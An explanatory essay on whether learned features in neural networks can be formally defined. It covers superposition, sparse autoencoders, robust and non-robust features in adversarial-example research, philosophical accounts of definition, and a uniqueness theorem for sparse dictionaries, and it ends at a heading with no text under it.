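# Whether a learned feature in a neural network can be formally defined, and how researchers work without a definition

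## What a feature is taken to be, and what a definition would have to do

A feature of a neural network is, loosely, a property of the input that the network has learned to detect and use. For example, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) showed in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* that a network trained to classify the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, learns that a bright blue background usually means "plane". They call this the "sky" feature. Clear cases are easy to recognize, but it is much harder to say where the property begins. A bird against pale haze, a ship under a thin strip of blue and a plane on a runway at dusk all have some sky, and no agreed rule settles which of them have the feature.

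Researchers use the word "feature" for things as different as a wheel, a curved edge and a mention of tennis. It is the basic term of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what trained networks do by finding the mechanisms inside them. Bereska and Gavves (2024) call the notion of a feature "central yet elusive" in their review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found a satisfactory definition hard to produce and put forward three tentative ones. The lack of a definition matters in practice because researchers count features, look for the same feature in two networks, and announce that a method has found some, all of which depends on what counts as a feature. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that "feature" can stand for different quantities in different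 papers, which makes the results hard to compare.

### Units, activations and directions

A neural network is a chain of layers, and each layer is a row of units, also called neurons. A CIFAR-10 photograph enters as 3,072 numbers: a red, a green and a blue value for each of its 1,024 pixels. A unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. A common one, the ReLU, keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation, which goes on to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the last layer gives the right class for most of the photographs, without anyone instructing the network to look for particular things such as sky.

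The activations of one layer, written in a row, form a vector. Suppose a layer has three units and a photograph produces the activations (2, 1, 0). A direction is a fixed vector in the same space, such as (0.8, 0.6, 0). To measure how strongly the photograph activates that direction, one multiplies matching entries and adds the products: 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2.2. A single unit is also a direction; the first unit corresponds to (1, 0, 0), which gives a value of 2.

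Early researchers looked for features in single units and layers, with some success. Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) how Zeiler and Fergus found edge detectors in the early layers of an image classifier and responses to more complex patterns in deeper layers. Others found single units in text-reading networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length.

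But in some layers there is no reason to expect single units to correspond to features. Elhage and colleagues explain this using word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a language model. One could apply any invertible linear transformation to these vectors and undo it in the weights that follow. The network's outputs would stay the same, but the embedding's units would have different activations. A function such as the ReLU, which acts on each unit separately, breaks this symmetry, so units in layers that have one may line up with features, though often they do not. Elhage and colleagues therefore use a more general picture, in which features are directions. If an input contains several features, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Only this sum has to be linear, and the network can compute the strength of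 a feature such as "sky" from the pixels in an arbitrarily complicated way. Elhage and colleagues also note that whether a network fits this picture depends on what one considers its features to be.

### Polysemantic units and superposition

Many units are hard to describe with a single label. Bereska and Gavves mention a unit that activates for both pictures of cats and pictures of cars. Such a unit is called polysemantic. This may happen simply because the network gives each feature its own direction, all of them perpendicular, but the directions do not line up with the units, so every unit contributes to several features. A more consequential explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that the layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

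A layer with two units has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can represent three features, such as sky, wheel and fur, if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When a photograph contains only sky, a reading along the sky direction gives 1 and a reading along each of the others gives −0.5, which a ReLU in the next layer turns into zero. When a photograph contains both sky and a wheel, each of them reads 0.5 instead of 1, an error called interference. Interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each occurs in few inputs, because two of them then seldom occur together. Larger layers also have more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units. Elhage and colleagues found that very small networks learn such arrangements on artificial data.

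The hypothesis compares the number of features with the number of dimensions, so it needs a way to count features. The formal model in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), starts from a complete list of features, each a function of the input, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". In this model, features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoding rule can still recover the value of each to within a stated tolerance. Researchers write the list themselves when they create an artificial dataset, but as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has it for a network that has learned from real photographs. Researchers then have to estimate the features from the activations or the weights.

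### How a sparse autoencoder works

A popular tool for that estimate is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list. For example, a layer of two units might have the activation vector (4, 3), and the autoencoder's list might have three entries, called latents, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The encoder turns the activation vector into one non-negative number for each latent. The decoder multiplies each direction by its number and adds the results to approximate (4, 3). Training lowers the sum of the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between the original and rebuilt vectors, and a sparsity penalty, which here is 0.1 times the total of the three numbers. If the encoder outputs (4, 3, 0), the decoder rebuilds the vector exactly, so the error is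 zero and the penalty is 0.7. If it outputs (0, 0, 5), the error is still zero, because 5 × (0.8, 0.6) is also (4, 3), but the penalty falls to 0.5. Training therefore favours the second output, which has one active latent instead of two. Real autoencoders learn the directions at the same time, from very many activation vectors, and may have thousands or millions of latents. Some cap the number of active latents instead of using a penalty.

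Both descriptions in the example are perfectly accurate, and the researcher's preference for few active latents decides between them. Training uses no labels, so someone names each latent afterwards by looking at the photographs that activate it most strongly. If they show blue backgrounds, that person might write down "sky". The name does not settle whether the latent is a feature of the network. According to Joshi and colleagues, the direct evidence supports the claim that the autoencoder has found a sparse way to rewrite the activations it saw, but does not yet establish that the latents match one unique set of concepts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) goes further and denies that such latents form a unique decomposition.

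### The part of the network and the property in the world

Some of the confusion arises simply because "feature" names two different things. It can mean something inside the network, such as a unit or a direction, or something in the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates the two with a pair of terms from the philosophy of mind. The vehicle is the part of the system that carries a representation, and the content is the outside condition it represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content.

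Williams collected examples of this confusion between vehicles and contents in an earlier essay, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*. An influential 2020 article by Olah and colleagues describes features as "connected by weights", which can only be true of vehicles, but elsewhere it describes units that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are contents. Elhage and colleagues mostly use the word for contents, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but at one point they count curve detectors, which are vehicles, as a feature.

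In the running example, the content is a blue background and the vehicle is perhaps a direction in one of the later layers. A researcher can know one without knowing the other. Someone who finds a direction that raises the network's score for "plane" whenever it is active has found a vehicle, but its content might be sky, blueness of any kind, or a large area without texture. If these nearly always occur together in the training photographs, the researcher can't tell from the photographs alone which one the direction represents. Conversely, someone may have a folder of photographs that plainly show sky but not know which part of the network responds to it. Williams and colleagues treat these as separate lines of research, one into what networks represent and one into which parts do the representing. The first raises an old philosophical problem, called the theory of content, about what makes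 a representation stand for cats and not for cat-shaped things. The candidates include its relation to inputs, to outputs, to the training examples and to other representations, and philosophers have not settled on one.

Current definitions differ on whether a feature is a vehicle (a part of the network's representation) or a content (what is represented). Joshi and colleagues define a feature as any subspace of a layer's activation space, which makes it purely a vehicle. Shi and colleagues start from interpretable properties of the data, which are contents. Bereska and Gavves define features as the units of a network's representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, and they expressly allow for features that match no human concept. Two researchers may therefore disagree about whether a network "has" a sky feature only because they define "feature" differently.

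### Conditions, measurements and examples

The most demanding kind of definition gives necessary and sufficient conditions, which every case meets and nothing else does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) grades such definitions partly by their counterexamples, ranking a definition with no possible counterexamples above one that merely has no actual ones. The difference matters for networks because they constantly receive new inputs. A rule such as "most pixels along the upper edge are predominantly blue" might fit every sky photograph in CIFAR-10 and still wrongly apply to a new photograph of a dog in front of a blue wall.

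An operational definition names a measuring procedure and a rule for reading the result. The idea goes back to the physicist Percy Bridgman, who concluded that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". On this view, measuring with a ruler and timing light give two different concepts of length, and we can use one name for both only because their results agree where both apply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), philosophers and psychologists now commonly regard this as an extreme and outmoded theory of meaning. Measuring procedures are still useful. For example, one could say that a photograph has the sky feature when a certain autoencoder latent exceeds 2. But by Bridgman's standard, a second autoencoder with a slightly different latent would measure a different feature, and somebody would have to check how far the two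 agree.

A word can also be defined by pointing to an example. Such an ostensive definition, as in "let the insect on that branch be called Charlie", relies on context and on what the listener can see. It can still be precise. "Let one foot be the present length of that rod" also defines by pointing, and it is more exact than the everyday notion it replaces. Pointing works less well when the example has many properties. A row of photographs of planes against blue sky is also a row of outdoor photographs, and of photographs with little detail near the edges. A viewer who learns "sky" from them relies on a sense of which resemblance matters, and the network may respond to a different one.

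### Carnap's requirements and Strawson's objection

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the best-known account of how to replace a vague concept with a better one, a procedure he called explication. The first step is to make the old concept "as clear as possible by informal explanations and examples" (quoted in De Benedetto 2023). Pointing to examples is therefore part of Carnap's method, not an alternative to it. The second step is to replace the old concept with one that meets four requirements. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, goes through them using Carnap's example of "warmer", as the skin feels it, and "temperature".

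- Similarity: the new concept can do the old one's work in most cases. What feels warmer usually has the higher temperature.
- Exactness: explicit rules govern its use. Thermometers supply them for temperature.
- Fruitfulness: it allows general statements, such as the gas law that links temperature to pressure and volume.
- Simplicity: the rules and the laws are simple. Carnap uses this mainly to choose between candidates that do equally well on the rest.

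All of these are matters of degree, and a definition may sacrifice some similarity to the original concept. Zoologists replaced the everyday concept "fish" with one that Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, simplifies to "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate". The new concept excluded whales and was better for biology. There is also no single correct replacement for a concept. Carnap found that scientists who said that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis might mean that it makes the hypothesis likely, or only that it makes it likelier than before. He defined each sense separately, which removed a paradox that had come from mixing them. "Feature" also seems to need two definitions, one for the vehicle and one for the content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* adds that a concept needs explication only when it is too unclear for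 the purpose at hand, which bears on the case for having no definition at all.

For similarity, a definition of a feature must mostly count sky, wheels and mentions of tennis as features, and mostly exclude arbitrary directions. For exactness, two people who apply it to the same network must get the same answer, including for the bird in the haze. For fruitfulness, it must support general statements, for instance about how many features a layer can hold or how removing one changes the output.

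The philosopher Peter Strawson thought that explication could miss the point. He argued that answering a question about an everyday concept with an exact scientific one is "to change the subject", like handing a physiology textbook to someone who wishes they understood the human heart. Carnap replied that many philosophical problems exist only because ordinary language is vague, so losing them does no harm. Pinder thinks the phrase understates Strawson's full argument, which is that everyday concepts serve more purposes than scientific ones do. For example, people who puzzle over how the same water can feel warm to one hand and cold to the other will not find their mistake in the theory of temperature.

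Strawson's objection has less force here than it had against Carnap's more ambitious projects, because Strawson was writing about words used in everyday life and in court, and "feature" in this sense is already a research term. The objection still applies to some proposals, such as Joshi and colleagues' definition of a feature as a subspace. That definition is exact and simple, but it counts every direction in the layer as a feature, including a random one that corresponds to nothing anyone could name. Joshi and colleagues know this, and treat the question of which features are meaningful as an empirical one that needs further evidence. But someone who wanted to know whether the classifier had learned "sky" was asking that question from the start, which the definition leaves open.

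## Defining a feature by what it predicts in the data

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function from inputs to real numbers. This definition refers only to the data, whereas Joshi and colleagues' later one refers only to the network's activations. For example, a rule that gives high numbers to photographs with a lot of blue background and low numbers to the rest is a "sky" feature, whether or not any network has learned it.

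Ilyas and colleagues wanted to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes too small for a person to notice but large enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer. They suspected that photographs contain patterns that predict the class well but that people cannot see, and that a tiny change can reverse these patterns. Earlier work tended to treat the errors as aberrations. To state their hypothesis, Ilyas and colleagues needed a definition of "feature" that included patterns nobody has a name for.

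### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions are for a task with two classes, such as dog (y = +1) and plane (y = −1). Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale every feature f so that it has a mean of zero and a variance of one over the data. Otherwise, multiplying a feature by ten would make it look ten times as predictive. Below, E is the average over images x and their labels y, and Δ(x) is the set of alterations δ that an attacker may make to x.

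- A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ.
- A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if E[inf y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, where "inf" means the lowest value that any δ in Δ(x) can produce.
- A feature is useful but non-robust if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but the second average is below zero.

Suppose half the images show dogs, and a "furry" score of +1 or −1 agrees with the label on 80% of images, with equally many errors in each class. Then y · f(x) is +1 on 80% of images and −1 on 20%, so the usefulness is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If small alterations to the images can flip the score from right to wrong on a further 10% of all images, the robust usefulness is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and "furry" is a robust feature. A faint texture might also agree with the label on 80% of images and so be just as useful on unaltered ones. But if alterations could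 flip its score from right to wrong on a further 40%, its robust usefulness would be 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which is worse than guessing.

In this framework, a classifier multiplies its features by weights, adds them up with a constant and takes the sign of the total. For a deep network, Ilyas and colleagues take the features to be the activations of the last layer before the output. Ordinary training uses anything that correlates with the label, whether or not it is robust. Adversarial training changes each training image in the most damaging permitted way before the network learns from it, which discourages reliance on features that are easy to reverse. Which features count as robust depends on Δ, the set of permitted changes, which researchers choose. For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues mostly allowed a total (Euclidean) change of up to 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, that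 changes each of an image's 3,072 numbers by a little under 1% of its range.

### Training on a robust model's features

The first experiment tested whether changing only the training images could make a network robust. Ilyas and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10. For each training photograph, they took another at random and adjusted its pixels until the network's last-layer activations for it nearly matched those for the first. They gave the adjusted photograph the first one's label. Any other features left over from the random photograph should be unrelated to that label. As a control, they built a second set in the same way using an ordinary network. They then trained new networks on each set, without adversarial training.

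| Training images and method | Accuracy on unaltered test images | Under attacks up to 0.25 | Under attacks up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robust model's features, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary model's features, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

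Classifiers trained on the two constructed datasets are about equally accurate, but only the dataset built from a robust model gives much protection against adversarial attacks. This shows that vulnerability depends partly on the data. The protection is still far weaker than adversarial training provides, and that gap became important in the later dispute.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

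In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues picked a new class for every training photograph, altered the photograph by at most 0.5 until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class, and labelled it with that class. A person would see normal photographs with wrong labels. In one version, they picked the new classes at random. In the other, they moved every class one place along the list, so that all planes became "car", all cars became "bird", and so on. Networks trained on these sets scored 63.3% and 43.7%, respectively, on ordinary test photographs with their true labels, where guessing would give 10%.

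The shifted version is the stronger evidence. In it, photographs of planes against blue sky are labelled "car", so a network that learned from the sky would call new planes cars. Its correct answers must therefore come from something else, most likely the alterations. When Ilyas and colleagues made the alterations with an adversarially trained classifier instead, the new network behaved as a person would expect, giving the true class for only 5.8% of test photographs and the shifted class for 65.5%.

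These results have held up well. The journal *Distill* invited other researchers to examine them, and Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, report several successful replications and no failed ones. Two of the replicators had started out sceptical. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random version on five sets of medical images. Their networks reached 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. They also found a drawback to relying on nonrobust features. An ordinary network did better than an adversarially trained one on clean tissue slides, but scored 24.89% against the other's 45.78% on slides with added noise, blur and similar damage.

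### What the definition lets in

By Carnap's standards the definition is exact, and it has been fruitful: it led to experiments that could have failed and didn't. It is much weaker on similarity to what researchers usually mean by a feature. Every function counts, including a checksum of the pixel values or the network's own final score for "plane". Requiring usefulness removes the checksum but not the final score. It also doesn't help with counting, because one can mix any two useful features in any positive proportions, rescale the result, and have another useful feature. The question of how many features a network has learned then has no sensible answer. (Definitions based on causal effects have a parallel problem.)

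The definition was partly meant to admit functions that nobody would recognize. A definition limited to things like ears and tails would have ruled out in advance what the experiments found. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, Buckner takes seriously the possibility that networks detect features that are useful for prediction but inscrutable to people. But the definition should also exclude the countless functions a network doesn't use, and it leaves that to the network's last layer.

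A feature that is useful on average can also mislead on particular images, as the furry score does on one image in five. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for such errors in 50,000 unaltered photographs from ImageNet, a much larger image collection. An adversarially trained network was right and an ordinary one wrong on 4.28% of them, and the reverse was true on 10.00%. Any two imperfect classifiers will disagree on some images, so the 4.28% proves little by itself. The stronger evidence is that removing fine detail from those photographs corrected the ordinary network on 31.8% of them. Yet when Zhang and colleagues transplanted the fine detail into other photographs, the ordinary network gave the same wrong answer only 0.17% of the time. This fits the view that a feature is a function of the whole image better than the view that it is a pattern one could cut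 out and paste elsewhere.

### Mixtures and twins

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may not capture non-robust features "exactly as we intuitively might think of them". For example, a mixture of a useful, robust feature and a useless, fragile one can count as useful and non-robust. They credit this example to Gabriel Goh, who sets it out in one of the *Distill* comments, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019).

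Suppose that planes are the positive class, that a sky score has a usefulness of 0.6, and that no permitted alteration can push it more than 0.1 towards the wrong class. A second score, for a faint checkerboard pattern, is unrelated to either the class or the sky, but an alteration can push it by 2. The mixture 0.8 × sky + 0.6 × checkerboard has a variance of one and a usefulness of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. An alteration that pushes both scores at once subtracts 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.28, which leaves −0.80. The definition therefore classes the mixture as a useful, non-robust feature, although all of its usefulness comes from the sky score.

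Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that such mixtures can't explain the shifted-label experiment. The alteration would reverse only the checkerboard part. The sky would stay in the picture with the wrong label, so the new network would fail on real photographs. This is a good defence of the experiment, but they acknowledge that the objection to the definition holds. Goh says that finding a short definition that separates the two cases is an open problem.

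Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, goes further and calls the definition "vacuous", because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. For example, a function could equal the sky score on every photograph that could occur naturally, but have the opposite sign on slightly altered copies that never would. It would be as useful as the sky score without being robust. Allowing only functions that a certain kind of network could learn can exclude such features, but then the definition is no longer about the data alone. This seems to be the most serious objection, and none of the experiments resolves it.

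### Leaks, distillation and bugs

Other commenters questioned what networks learn from the relabelled images. Nakkiran notes that altering a photograph of a dog until a classifier calls it a plane may just make the picture slightly bluer, since planes usually appear against blue sky. In the random version of the experiment, a new network could then learn "blue means plane" from these faint traces. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. Its accuracy on real photographs was 23.5% after training on the random version, but only 6.81%, below chance, after training on the shifted one. Some of the 63.3% therefore probably comes from ordinary visible features, which makes 43.7% the more reliable figure.

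*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels without the alterations. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, had it label the training photographs, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled photographs scored 49.7% on the real test. Wallace describes this as distillation, meaning that the labels pass on what the first network had learned. Engstrom and colleagues agree, and say that the labels pass on features. If the first network calls a horse on grass a "frog", the second can learn that green backgrounds suggest frogs, which is often true. But people can see green backgrounds, so learning from wrong-looking labels isn't by itself evidence of features that people can't see.

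Nakkiran also built adversarial examples from which a network learns nothing useful, by searching for alterations that fool one network but not ten others trained on the same task. Under a common limit on alteration size, these examples fooled a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary adversarial examples. A network trained on them with shifted labels gave the true class for only 2.5% of test photographs and the shifted class for 75.9%. Nakkiran calls such examples "bugs", meaning quirks of one network that correspond to nothing in the data.

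Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never meant to deny that bugs exist, only to claim that fixing every bug would still leave the adversarial examples that come from useful features. That is a fair reply. They also say that networks trained on the shifted set learn more from the non-robust features than from the visible ones, but the evidence for this is mixed. In their own experiment, the score was 43.7% for true classes and 16.2% for shifted ones. In Nakkiran's replication with ordinary adversarial examples, the corresponding scores were 33.2% and 27.3% under one limit on alterations, and 23.7% and 40.4% under another. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another cause, which is that many features are crowded into few dimensions.

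### Usefulness under other training objectives

All of these experiments measure usefulness by how well a feature predicts labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn without labels. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 in the manner of the first experiment above. On each version they trained networks with four objectives:

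- predicting the label;
- matching differently cropped or recoloured copies of the same image;
- filling in hidden patches;
- removing added noise.

Li and colleagues then fitted a simple linear classifier to each network's activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained from the original images. The robust version kept at least 0.791 of the original accuracy under every training objective, while the non-robust version fell to 0.307 under the worst one. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training objective.

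Li and colleagues' result seems sound. They took their non-robust features from networks trained on labels, but that doesn't seem to explain why the features fit other objectives poorly. Robust features from such networks carried over well, and non-robust features from the other kinds of network did not. It is less clear whether the result shows that non-robust features aren't "real", because Li and colleagues changed the definition. They define a feature as a filter that turns one image into another, and its usefulness as its worst result over a list of objectives that the researcher has to choose. Ilyas and colleagues defined usefulness only in relation to the label.

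### Features of the data and faults of one model

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. They distinguish a feature, which is a unit in the classifier's last hidden layer, from a pattern, which is a set of inputs such as all images with a stop sign. This is close to the distinction between vehicle and content. To test their suggestion about non-robust features, they trained networks on shifted-label images and tested them on images built from a robust model's features. If robust and non-robust features were unrelated, the networks should have done no better than chance. On a nine-class set of animal photographs they scored between 21.8% and 24.4%, about twice the chance level of 11.1%. On CIFAR-10 they scored between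 11.1% and 14.3%, only slightly above the chance level of 10%.

That test assumes that images built from a robust model contain only robust features, which now looks doubtful. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) set out to distinguish Nakkiran's bugs from alterations that change real features of the data. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and compared the copies' average output before and after the alteration. They scaled the difference so that 1 is the typical difference between unaltered images from the two classes concerned. A value near 1 means that the alteration shifts the copies' output about as much as a change of class would, so it has changed something that networks generally learn from the data. A value near 0 means that the alteration fools only the attacked network.

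For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 64.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 when each pixel value could change by at most 1/255 of its range. That share fell to 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. So very small alterations mostly exploit bugs, while larger ones mostly change features. Crawford and colleagues regard this as a continuum, and the 0.1 threshold is only one of three they report. The measure assumes that networks with different starting weights learn the same features. If all five networks had the same fault, the measure would count it as a feature of the data.

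Crawford and colleagues then returned to the gap in the first experiment. At 8/255, an adversarially trained network was still right on 61.6% of images, while a network trained on the robust image set was right on only 2.0%. Bugs do not seem to explain the second network's failures, because fewer than one in ten of the successful attacks on it scored below 0.1. It had apparently learned non-robust features from images that were supposed to contain none. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the features a network learns depend on how it processes the images as well as on the dataset. If they are right, a definition that refers only to the data cannot determine which features a network has learned.

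## Defining features as the parts of a unique sparse description

A definition can also start from the network's activations, as Joshi and colleagues' does, but theirs counts every direction in a layer as a feature. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) add a requirement that excludes nearly all of them. A direction must belong to the most economical list of directions from which every activation vector in the layer can be built using only a few at a time. They prove that under certain conditions only one such list exists. This is the strongest case for a purely mathematical definition. Where the conditions hold, it excludes random directions and mixtures of two features, and it gives a definite number of features without anyone having to judge what a direction represents.

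### Dictionary size and description length

Peng and colleagues study language models, but the same mathematics applies to images. They postulate that f(x) = Az(x), where f(x) is the activation vector for an input x and has d numbers. The M columns of the matrix A are directions of length 1, and z(x) is a list of M nonnegative strengths, at most K of which are above zero. If a photograph has a strength of 2 for sky, 1 for wheel and 0 for everything else, its activation vector is twice the sky direction plus the wheel direction.

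The dictionary size, M, may be very large while the description length, K, stays small. For example, the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title" might activate features for tennis, each player, an event in England and a decisive victory, and leave all the others at zero.

The postulate also requires that it be possible to recover the strengths from the activation vector. When M is larger than d, many different lists of strengths give the same vector, so this is possible only if the lists are sparse and the directions differ enough. The exact condition is that ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some fixed γ above zero and every list v with at most 2K non-zero entries. The limit is 2K because two descriptions with at most K non-zero entries each can differ in at most 2K places. If both gave the same activation vector, their difference v would satisfy Av = 0, so v would be zero and the descriptions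 identical.

Any 2K of the directions must therefore be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The small autoencoder described earlier, which could rebuild (4, 3) in two ways, fails this condition for K = 2 because four directions in two dimensions cannot be linearly independent.

### The uniqueness theorem

The theorem compares the postulated dictionary with any rival that meets the same condition and also rebuilds every activation vector exactly. Suppose the rival has size m and description length k. Peng and colleagues call it efficient if any one of these is true:

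- it has the same size and the same description length (m = M and k = K);
- it has a shorter description length (k < K);
- it is smaller, and its description length is less than double (m < M and k < 2K).

The theorem states that any efficient alternative to the original dictionary must be the same dictionary with its entries in a different order. So no exact dictionary has a shorter description length, and any smaller one needs at least 2K directions for some inputs. A layer's own units form a smaller but inefficient dictionary of this kind, since there are only d of them but hundreds may be active at once. Earlier theorems had established uniqueness only among dictionaries with the same M and K.

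With a smaller dictionary, the description length usually much more than doubles. Peng and colleagues prove that, for almost every choice of directions, a rival dictionary with more than d entries has a description length of at least 1 + (d − 1)(M − m)/M. In a layer of 3,072 dimensions, leaving out a tenth of the dictionary would raise the description length to at least 309. They used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and published proofs that a computer can check.

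Their example of a bad dictionary entry is the word "sidewalktree". Someone who looks out every day at a tree beside a sidewalk could describe the view with this one word instead of two. But describing a tree on its own would then take a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the sidewalk. This vocabulary has as many words as one with "tree" and "sidewalk", but needs two of them to describe a lone tree instead of one. If "tree" is (1, 0) and "sidewalk" is (0, 1), then "sidewalktree" is about (0.71, 0.71) and "nosidewalk" is (0, −1). A lone tree is about 1.41 times "sidewalktree" plus 1 times "nosidewalk". A lone sidewalk would need yet another word, since strengths can't be negative.

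"Plane against blue sky" could be an entry of the same kind for CIFAR-10. Separate entries for "plane" and "sky" are more compact because some photographs show birds in the sky and others show planes on runways.

### The richness condition and the proof

The theorem needs enough such photographs, a requirement called K-richness. Every set of K features must occur together in varied proportions. For K = 2, some photographs must contain both sky and wheels, and their pairs of strengths must not all fall on a finite number of lines through zero. They would all fall on one line if sky were always exactly twice as strong as wheel. No finite set of photographs can strictly satisfy this requirement, because one can draw a separate line through zero and each point. But a large enough finite set would exclude rivals of a given size and description length.

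The proof begins with any K features, such as sky and wheel for K = 2. Their combinations fill part of a plane. The rival dictionary represents each of these points using k of its own directions, and it has only finitely many sets of k directions. If each set covered at most a line in the plane, together they would cover only finitely many lines, which richness rules out. So at least one set must span the whole plane, which takes at least two directions. Therefore k can't be smaller than K.

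Now suppose the rival has the same size and description length as the original. Two of its directions must span the sky–wheel plane, and two must span the sky–fur plane. These planes meet only along the sky direction, so the two pairs must share a direction that lies along it. The shared direction can't point the opposite way from sky, because strengths are never negative. The same argument applies to the other features, so the two dictionaries are the same.

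That leaves a smaller rival with k < 2K. Each original direction is a sum of certain rival directions, so we can link it to those directions. Any group of up to 2K original directions is independent, so it has links to at least as many rival directions. Any group of up to K lies in the span of one set of k rival directions, so it has links to at most 2K − 1. Peng and colleagues show that, given these two facts, every original direction can be paired with a different rival direction. The rival therefore has at least M entries, which contradicts the assumption that it is smaller.

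The richness condition is the weak point, because real datasets contain too few combinations of features. Even 1,000 features taken five at a time make more than eight trillion combinations, while CIFAR-10 has 60,000 photographs. Many combinations could not occur in any sensible picture. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, makes this objection to the classical uniqueness results, which require exactly sparse descriptions whose features combine freely. Real activations break those conditions because their features occur together. Levine lists as an open problem determining when an autoencoder finds the true directions and when it merges features that tend to occur together.

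The theorem also doesn't prove that any real network satisfies the postulate. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that one could take the theorem's surprisingly strong conclusion as evidence against the postulate.

### Recovering features with too small a dictionary

In practice nobody knows M, and a trained autoencoder rebuilds activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues' second main result, the recovery principle, addresses both problems. It concerns a dictionary with fewer than M entries, the right description length, and an average error within a constant factor of the best possible.

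Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all features except the m most common. If pᵢ ≥ C × T(m), the small dictionary contains a direction close to that of feature i, and the corresponding latent is active on nearly the same inputs. The constant C depends on how close the match must be, but not on m or M. So a small dictionary should contain the most common features, and a larger one should keep them and add rarer ones.

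The conditions are weaker than richness because not every combination of features has to occur. But any two features must sometimes occur apart, and their strengths must vary smoothly over a range. The theorem also assumes that every input has exactly K active features, which is hard to believe for photographs as different as a plane in an empty sky and a truck in a busy street.

The theorem also guarantees only a modest number of features. If the share of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i², that number grows with the square root of the dictionary size, so a dictionary 100 times larger is guaranteed to recover only ten times as many. Results on simulated data were much better, so the bound is probably loose. Peng and colleagues also tested the principle on two real text-embedding models, with encouraging results.

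Hierarchies need a separate theorem, because they break the rule that any two features sometimes occur apart. If every photograph with clouds also has sky, one can add some of the cloud strength to the sky strength and subtract a matching amount of the sky direction from the cloud direction. Writing s and c for the strengths and **s** and **c** for the directions, we have

s**s** + c**c** = (s + λc)**s** + c(**c** − λ**s**)

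for any λ. With λ at or above zero, both sides use two non-negative strengths that are above zero on the same photographs. The theorem recovers which inputs activate each feature, but it can't say which direction is the true one for clouds. For features in a hierarchy, then, the definition leaves the vehicle partly open, even though it started from the network's activations.

### Representational atoms

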